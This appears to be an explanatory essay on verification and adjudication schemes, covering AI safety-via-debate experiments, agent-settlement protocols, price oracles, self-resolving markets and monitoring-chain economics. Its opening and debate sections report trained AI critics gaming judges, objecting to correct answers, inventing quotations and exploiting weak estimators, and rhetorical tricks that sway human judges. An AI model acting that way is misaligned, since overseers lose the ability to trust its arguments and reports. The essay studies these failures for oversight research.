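The judge stayed reliable much longer with a critic. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when training used the answer key, so the critic closed 45% of the gap. Accuracy then held up instead of declining. This stability is worth more than the extra two points because someone without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

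The critic exploited the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, so the researchers limited them to 50 to 150 words. It also learned to object to solutions that were correct, despite instructions to confirm them, because it was rewarded when the solver lost. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations, and letting the solver reply recovered much of the lost accuracy.

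An adjudicator's error rate can't be measured once and then trusted, because each round of training searches for arguments that fool the adjudicator. One who is wrong 5% of the time at the start may be wrong far more often by the end. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive nonsense to be harder to spot where answers are a matter of judgement than in mathematics.

Training may also fail to find honest play. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports on language-model agents trained with prover-estimator debate on questions about long texts with checkable answers. The agents either learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou conclude that ordinary training methods can fail to reach an honest equilibrium even when one exists. A perfect human judge wouldn't fix this, because the problem arises before the ruling.

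### Judges who respond to style

The way a case is argued can sway people even when the evidence stays the same. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI-written debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most debates, one side used extra length, jargon, fallacies or an early framing of the case. These techniques moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit.

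A shift of that size can matter a lot when a judge's error rate is already near the limit. If a judge is wrong 28% of the time and a liar's style adds 8.6 points, the error rate passes the 33% limit. The honest side could use the same tricks, but then the verdict would depend partly on who used them better. The researchers also kept only tricks that had shifted at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

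### Demski's open-ended debate

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, AI researcher Abram Demski proposed a debate in which every ruling is provisional. Two models take turns, and after each turn a human decides whether the new argument seems to defeat the last one. If it does, the model that made it gains 1 point and the other loses 2. Either model may concede at any time without losing more points, and the debate may end at random after any turn.

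Suppose a player can make a convincing but false objection, and the opponent will expose it if the debate continues. The objection earns 1 point now and loses 2 points if there is another turn, which has probability *c*. Its average score is 1 − 2*c*, so conceding is better if *c* is above 50%. If the penalty were only 1 point, the average would be 1 − *c*, and lying would be better than conceding unless the debate was certain to continue. As in escalation without a final ruling, the incentive to be honest also fails if the players know which turn is last.

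Demski's honest equilibrium relies on every bad argument having a convincing rebuttal. But good arguments may also have convincing rebuttals that are false. A player who expects a convincing rebuttal might as well concede at once, whatever the truth is, so the game can have many equilibria. Honest play also creates a training problem similar to the verifier's dilemma. If the players concede as soon as they hear the truth, they get little practice at exposing lies.

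After a discussion with the researcher Rohin Shah, Demski conceded that if a dishonest player can always find another convincing reply, the human can't tell honest play from dishonest play. Shah suggested assuming that such replies eventually run out. Demski preferred to assume only that they are harder to find during training. Either way, the provisional rulings depend on the human recognising the truth more often than not, and they take more of the human's time than a single ruling at the end.

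### The human as one more vote

*RAILS* (De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) proposes rules for settling deals carried out by AI agents, such as one that buys a $40,000 part for a company. The losing side can forfeit money. Several verifiers, which may be programs or AI models, each judge whether the agent did what it promised and list the evidence they used. The system weights their verdicts by past reliability and ignores any verifier that relied on evidence below a minimum grade agreed in advance.

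A human arbiter joins the highest-risk deals from the start, and others when the verifiers can't reach the required confidence. In the proposal, human review is expected to take minutes or hours, so routine deals settle automatically. But the human has only one vote, under the same rules as the AI verifiers. If two verifiers wrongly approve a part while a third and the human reject it, the vote is tied when all four have equal weight. If the deal required outside receipts and the human relied even partly on the agent's unsupported account, the human's vote gets no weight and the part is wrongly approved.

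The final adjudicator in RAILS is therefore the weighted vote. Someone deciding whether to cheat has to predict how the whole panel will vote, and fooling two AI verifiers may be enough to cancel out an expert who judges correctly. A designer could give the human enough weight to outvote everyone else, and the result would then depend on the expert's error rate. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan say that their rules guarantee only the grade of the evidence behind a settlement, and that a verifier can still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

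A party can appeal before a settlement becomes final, which sends the case back to the verifiers with any new evidence. If the dispute remains unresolved, the case closes as "UNVERIFIABLE".

### Questions no expert can settle

Some claims will stay in dispute no matter how good the expert is. An AI system might reach a correct result by reasoning that no person could follow, even with unlimited time. The evidence may be almost evenly split, with 50 of 99 studies supporting a claim. Or people may want different things, as when two editors disagree about which summary of a report is better. A panel can then establish which summary most people prefer, but those who prefer the other one are not lying.

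A scheme still needs a rule for these cases, and that rule determines who pays. Prover-estimator debate rejects a claim that lacks a stable argument. In training, this teaches a model to avoid claims it can't support, including some true ones. When people put down deposits on their claims, the same rule takes money from those whose claims were true but lacked a stable argument.

Suppose a company deposits $20,000 to back its claim that its AI-written software has no serious flaw. Nobody has found one, but no expert can prove that none exists. If the company must prove its claim, anyone can take the deposit by disputing it. If the challenger must show a flaw, the company keeps its deposit even when it has hidden a flaw too well for anyone to find. If both sides get refunds, a company that hides its flaws well still risks nothing.

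## Schemes that try to do without a final adjudicator

The symmetry argument applies only to schemes whose payments depend on which answer wins. A scheme can avoid it if payments also depend on something that varies with the truth. One test of such a scheme is whether a truthful person would still make money if everyone else had agreed to back a false answer.

### Prices that anyone can trade against

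openOracle, a design for reporting the price of one token in terms of another, passes this test. In the *Proposal for a trust-minimized price oracle*, a reported price is also an offer to buy and sell at that price. Suppose ether is worth $3,000 and a liar wants the oracle to report $1,500. He has to deposit 0.1 ETH and $150, and anyone may trade against him at his own price. In the proposal's example, a disputer has ten seconds to respond:

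1. She pays $150 and takes his 0.1 ETH, which is worth $300.
2. The liar receives her $150 and gets his own $150 back. His deposit was worth $450, so he has lost $150 and she has gained it.
3. She must post a price of her own, with 1.5 times as much ETH. She deposits 0.15 ETH and $450, which implies a price of $3,000, and the clock restarts.

If he had reported too high a price, she would have sold him ETH instead. Either way, he loses the amount of ETH he deposited times the error in his price. To lie again, he must trade against her fair offer and then deposit 0.225 ETH at $1,500, losing another $337.50. A third lie costs $759, and a twelfth would cost $1.1 million.

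The disputer's profit doesn't depend on which price becomes final, because once she has bought ETH at half price, she can sell it elsewhere for $3,000. A disputer on Reality.eth, by contrast, loses her stake if the false answer wins.

Honest reporting still needs at least one person who has no interest in the false price and can get a trade through before the deadline. An attacker who can block other people's transactions for ten seconds can profit from posting a false price. The proposal therefore recommends longer waits on Ethereum's main chain, and treats blocking as a hard limit on how much money the oracle can protect on cheaper chains.

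Small errors also survive. Each new reporter pays the previous one a fee, so nobody corrects an error that is smaller than the fee and other costs. If these come to 1% and ether is trading at $3,000, the oracle might report $2,980. Someone whose contract tracks the value of $1 million of ether would lose less than $10,000, but someone with a bet that pays $1 million if ether is above $2,990 would lose the full $1 million. The proposal acknowledges that it can't prove any limit on losses from such all-or-nothing bets. Lower fees would reduce the error, but ordinary price movements would then trigger more disputes and delay the result.

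openOracle can't settle whether Strategy sold any bitcoin in May, because a disputer needs something to buy that is worth more if the answer is Yes. Suppose the liar offers to sell, for five cents, a token that pays $1 if Strategy sold. The token is a bargain only if somebody will eventually pay the dollar. If the same oracle decides that, the token is worthless once the lie becomes final, and the disputer is again betting on which answer wins. If another oracle decides, that oracle's adjudicator gives the token its value. Even last month's price of ether is out of reach, because nobody can trade at it today.

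### Markets that settle on their own last forecast

Some questions, such as what would have happened under a different policy, have no observable outcome. For these, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose paying forecasters for predicting a later forecaster's report.

People arrive one at a time. Each has some private evidence, sees all the earlier forecasts and reports a probability. After every report, the market ends with a small fixed probability. The last few forecasters, *k* of them, receive a flat fee. If the forecast before hers was *p*, hers is *q* and the last one is *r*, each of the others earns

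*r* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

Suppose the market pays $100 per unit of this score, and a forecaster raises the probability of Yes from 50% to 80%. She gains $33 if the last forecast is 90% and loses $50 if it is 30%. If she is honest and others believe her, she should expect the last forecast to be 80% on average, though later evidence may move it up or down. She should therefore expect a profit of about $19.

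The danger is that a forecaster can influence the later forecast that determines her pay. Srinivasan and colleagues give the example of a forecaster whose evidence will lead her to a probability of either 49% or 99%. It leads her to 49%, and the next forecaster, whose report determines her pay, knows almost nothing. If she truthfully reports 49%, she earns about nothing. If she reports 99%, the next forecaster believes her and also reports about 99%, so she earns about $64.

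Their solution is to put enough people between her and the last forecaster for the others' evidence to drown out her lie. They prove that with a large enough *k*, honesty is a strict equilibrium, meaning that anyone who deviates alone expects to earn less. The random ending matters because nobody knows whether she is among the last few, so everyone has some chance of being paid by score. The proof assumes that:

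- everyone is rational, doesn't mind risk, and starts from the same beliefs, and all of this is common knowledge;
- different pieces of evidence lead to different forecasts, so that people can work out what earlier forecasters saw;
- once the truth is fixed, one person's evidence reveals nothing further about another's;
- everybody's evidence is at least slightly informative, and nobody's is conclusive.

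The number of people needed depends heavily on how reliable their evidence is. If everyone's evidence points to the truth 70% of the time, a *k* of six satisfies the paper's formula. If the pool mixes people whose evidence is right 55% of the time with people whose evidence is right 90% of the time, the formula requires a *k* of about 1,500. Fewer people may be enough in practice, because the formula gives a number that is guaranteed to be sufficient but may not be the smallest that works.

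These assumptions don't fit the disputes that stake escalation is meant for. If anyone can read Strategy's filing, everyone has the same conclusive evidence. If everyone has read the same misleading article, the last forecaster has no independent evidence to correct it. The model also leaves out the outside prize. A liar with $1 million to gain from a false forecast won't be deterred by losing $50 on his own report.

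Even when the assumptions hold, honesty isn't the only equilibrium. Everyone could report 50% whatever they know. A forecaster who honestly reported 80% would then lose $22, so nobody has a reason to report honestly. The formula pays only for changes to the previous forecast, so scored forecasters earn nothing in this equilibrium, except possibly the first, who can gain by moving the market to the agreed number. Srinivasan and colleagues hope that this makes it unattractive. Everyone could also swap Yes and No, as in the lying twin case, which pays as well as honesty. They consider such coordination exceedingly unlikely, but a liar could pay forecasters to coordinate.

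*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such schemes, calls "self-resolving prediction market" a misnomer because the design is closer to peer prediction. The review is also sceptical of ordinary markets that settle on their own final price, since nothing outside such a market gives its shares any value. It describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, in which the forecasts were right 75% of the time. The replications took too long, so the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. But the traders had expected real outcomes to decide their pay, so this doesn't show that a market can work without real outcomes.

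In a self-resolving market, the last forecaster does the adjudicator's job. She sets everyone else's pay, nobody reviews her report, and the others are honest because they expect her to be. Srinivasan and colleagues also mention a version with an explicit final adjudicator, in which the designer puts *k* trusted people at the end instead and honesty in the earlier rounds follows by backward induction.

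### Guards who watch one another

If every checker needs another checker, the chain never ends. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) considers arranging the guards in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3.

He says the circle works if watching a guard makes that guard truthful, which is a large assumption. If all three agree to share the treasure, each can report that the guard they watch is honest, and nobody outside the circle will contradict them.

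Hurwicz supplements the circle with other checks. He thinks some people follow the rules for ethical reasons and have the power to make others follow them, and that good societies try to choose such people as judges. Voters can also remove officials who tolerate corruption, much as Augur's future customers can abandon a dishonest branch. Self-interest can sometimes lead officials to expose corruption too. In one of his examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials set up a sting that also advanced their own careers. In each of these examples, the chain ends with someone whose interests or principles favour the truth.

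Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, models a chain of monitors with no final adjudicator. The first monitor investigates a possible crime and may accuse the suspect. A second investigates whether that accusation was made up, a third investigates the second, and so on. Investigations cost money and sometimes miss wrongdoing. Each monitor cares only about money, and one who catches another lying can take a bribe to keep quiet.

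Two requirements push the payments up. The fine for a false accusation must be large enough that monitors don't accuse everybody to collect rewards. The reward for exposing a false accusation must be at least as large as that fine, or the guilty monitor could pay the next monitor more than the reward to stay silent. Suppose an investigation catches a false accusation half the time, and the next monitor always investigates honestly. A $10 reward for an accusation then needs a fine of at least $20, so the next monitor's reward must be at least $20, the next fine at least $40, and so on.

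Strulovici proves that in any equilibrium without bribery, no monitor investigates and reports truthfully unless rewards can grow without limit. The amounts in this example double, as the stakes do in an escalation scheme, and the example needs a trusted last round for the same reason. The result also counts against the Operator protocol if neighbouring verifiers can bribe one another.

### Ordering misconduct to test the monitor

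*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2012) gives a different answer, which works even when only the monitor sees what happened and checking takes effort. In a restaurant example from an earlier draft (Rahman 2010), Ann pays Bob to count the till every night and report whether it matches the bills. If she pays a bonus for finding a mismatch, he can report one without counting. If she pays the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count.

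Ann solves this by secretly taking money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. This resembles Truebit's planted errors, and Rahman notes that many organisations do something similar. For example, airport authorities superimpose images of bombs on baggage screens to see whether inspectors notice.

Rahman also works out the payments. If Ann tests Bob on a share *t* of nights and counting costs him $1 of effort, he should earn 1/(1 − *t*) dollars for correctly reporting a match and 1/*t* dollars for correctly reporting a mismatch. With tests on 5% of nights, these are $1.05 and $20. Bob then earns an average of $2 a night by counting, or $1 after subtracting his effort. He would also average $1 if he didn't count and always reported "match" or always "mismatch", so slightly higher payments are enough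 to make counting better. If Ann tests him on only 1% of nights, the larger payment rises to $100, but his average from counting stays at $2.

If a waiter stole the money, Bob loses his pay by reporting the mismatch, because Ann knows she didn't take the money herself. He reports it anyway because he can't tell a theft from a test. With the payments above, reporting is the better choice as long as Ann causes more than 5% of mismatches.

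The regress stops because some of Bob's failings don't matter. If he departs from his instructions without ever changing the pattern of his reports, the reports still reveal a theft. So Ann only has to discourage departures that change this pattern, and her tests can detect those.

Ann must know the right answer on every night that affects Bob's pay, and Bob must not know which nights are tests. In Rahman's more formal example, a principal secretly tells a worker, Friday, to work or to shirk, and pays a monitor, Robinson, for reporting which Friday did. If Friday reveals his orders, Robinson can collect his pay without checking, and both can be idle. Strulovici points out that the principal and the worker could also corrupt each other.

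Rahman also describes a version without secret orders. Friday decides at random whether to work, and payment depends on whether his report of what he did agrees with Robinson's. But both can then stay idle and report that Friday worked, and neither would gain by changing alone. Without a secret order known to the principal, honest reporting again has no advantage.

An oracle could copy Ann by mixing questions with known answers into the real ones. Somebody would first have to establish those answers, and checkers would have to be unable to tell the test questions from the real ones. A question with $1 million at stake is easy to recognize as real. Even if it weren't, a liar could offer Bob far more than the $20 he stands to lose. Such tests give people a reason to do routine checking carefully, but they don't protect an individual answer that is worth a lot of money.

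### Where chains of trust end

AI developers face the same regress when they use one model to check another. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, calls it "trust recursion" and argues that a chain of checkers can end in three ways:

- **A proof checker.** This is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Anyone can run it, and it doesn't matter who wrote the proof.
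- **A definition.** Whether a number solves an equation depends only on what the equation means.
- **An agreed standard.** A laboratory checks its scales against a better set, which somebody checked against a better set still, until the chain reaches a unit fixed by convention.

Yin requires the source of the correct answer to be independent of whatever produced the answer under test. A second language model isn't on the list because it may make the same mistakes as the first.

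A verification chain can end properly and still settle the wrong question. In one of Yin's examples, the correct solutions to a problem were 0 and 2, and an AI system proposed only 2. Substituting 2 into the problem confirmed that it worked but couldn't reveal the missing solution, which a program that solved for the whole set could find. Proof checkers have a similar gap. Yin describes Safe, a system that uses the proof checker Lean to check each step of a model's mathematical reasoning. Lean can establish that a proof supports the stated theorem, but an AI model wrote the statement, and Lean can't check whether it matches what the user asked.

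The checker in Yin's own system passed all 42 of its unit tests. But over three runs on 20 mathematics problems, the full system solved 16, 15 and 13, while the language model alone solved all 20 every time. Yin attributes most of the variation to how the language model split up the problems, since a reliable checker is little help if it receives the wrong sub-problems. These results come from only 20 problems and one model, so they illustrate the problem more than they measure its size.

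An agreed standard can also replace a hard question with an easier one. Yin used a medical scoring rule for appendicitis to judge a model's diagnoses of fictional patients. One patient was missing test results, so the possible scores ranged from 3 to 8, and the rule didn't support the model's confident diagnosis. The rule can settle whether the record justifies a diagnosis under the accepted standard, but not whether the patient has appendicitis.

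Facts about the world have no proof checker. Yin thinks a verifier can at best compare an answer about them with independent evidence. A market can make a question easier to check by counting a sale only if the company confirms it by the deadline, as Polymarket did with Strategy, but someone must still decide whether a disputed filing meets the definition.

The table applies the test of a truthful person who stands alone against a lie.

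| Scheme | What happens to the truthful person | The adjudicator |
|---|---|---|
| openOracle | Profits by trading at the false price | Gone, but only for current market prices |
| Self-resolving market | Loses money | Now the last forecaster |
| Hurwicz's circle | Depends on whether another guard is honest | Now whichever guard can't be corrupted |
| Rahman's contract | Gets paid, because the principal knows the answer | Now the principal |
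| Proof checker | Wins, if the statement is right | Now a program and whoever wrote the statement |
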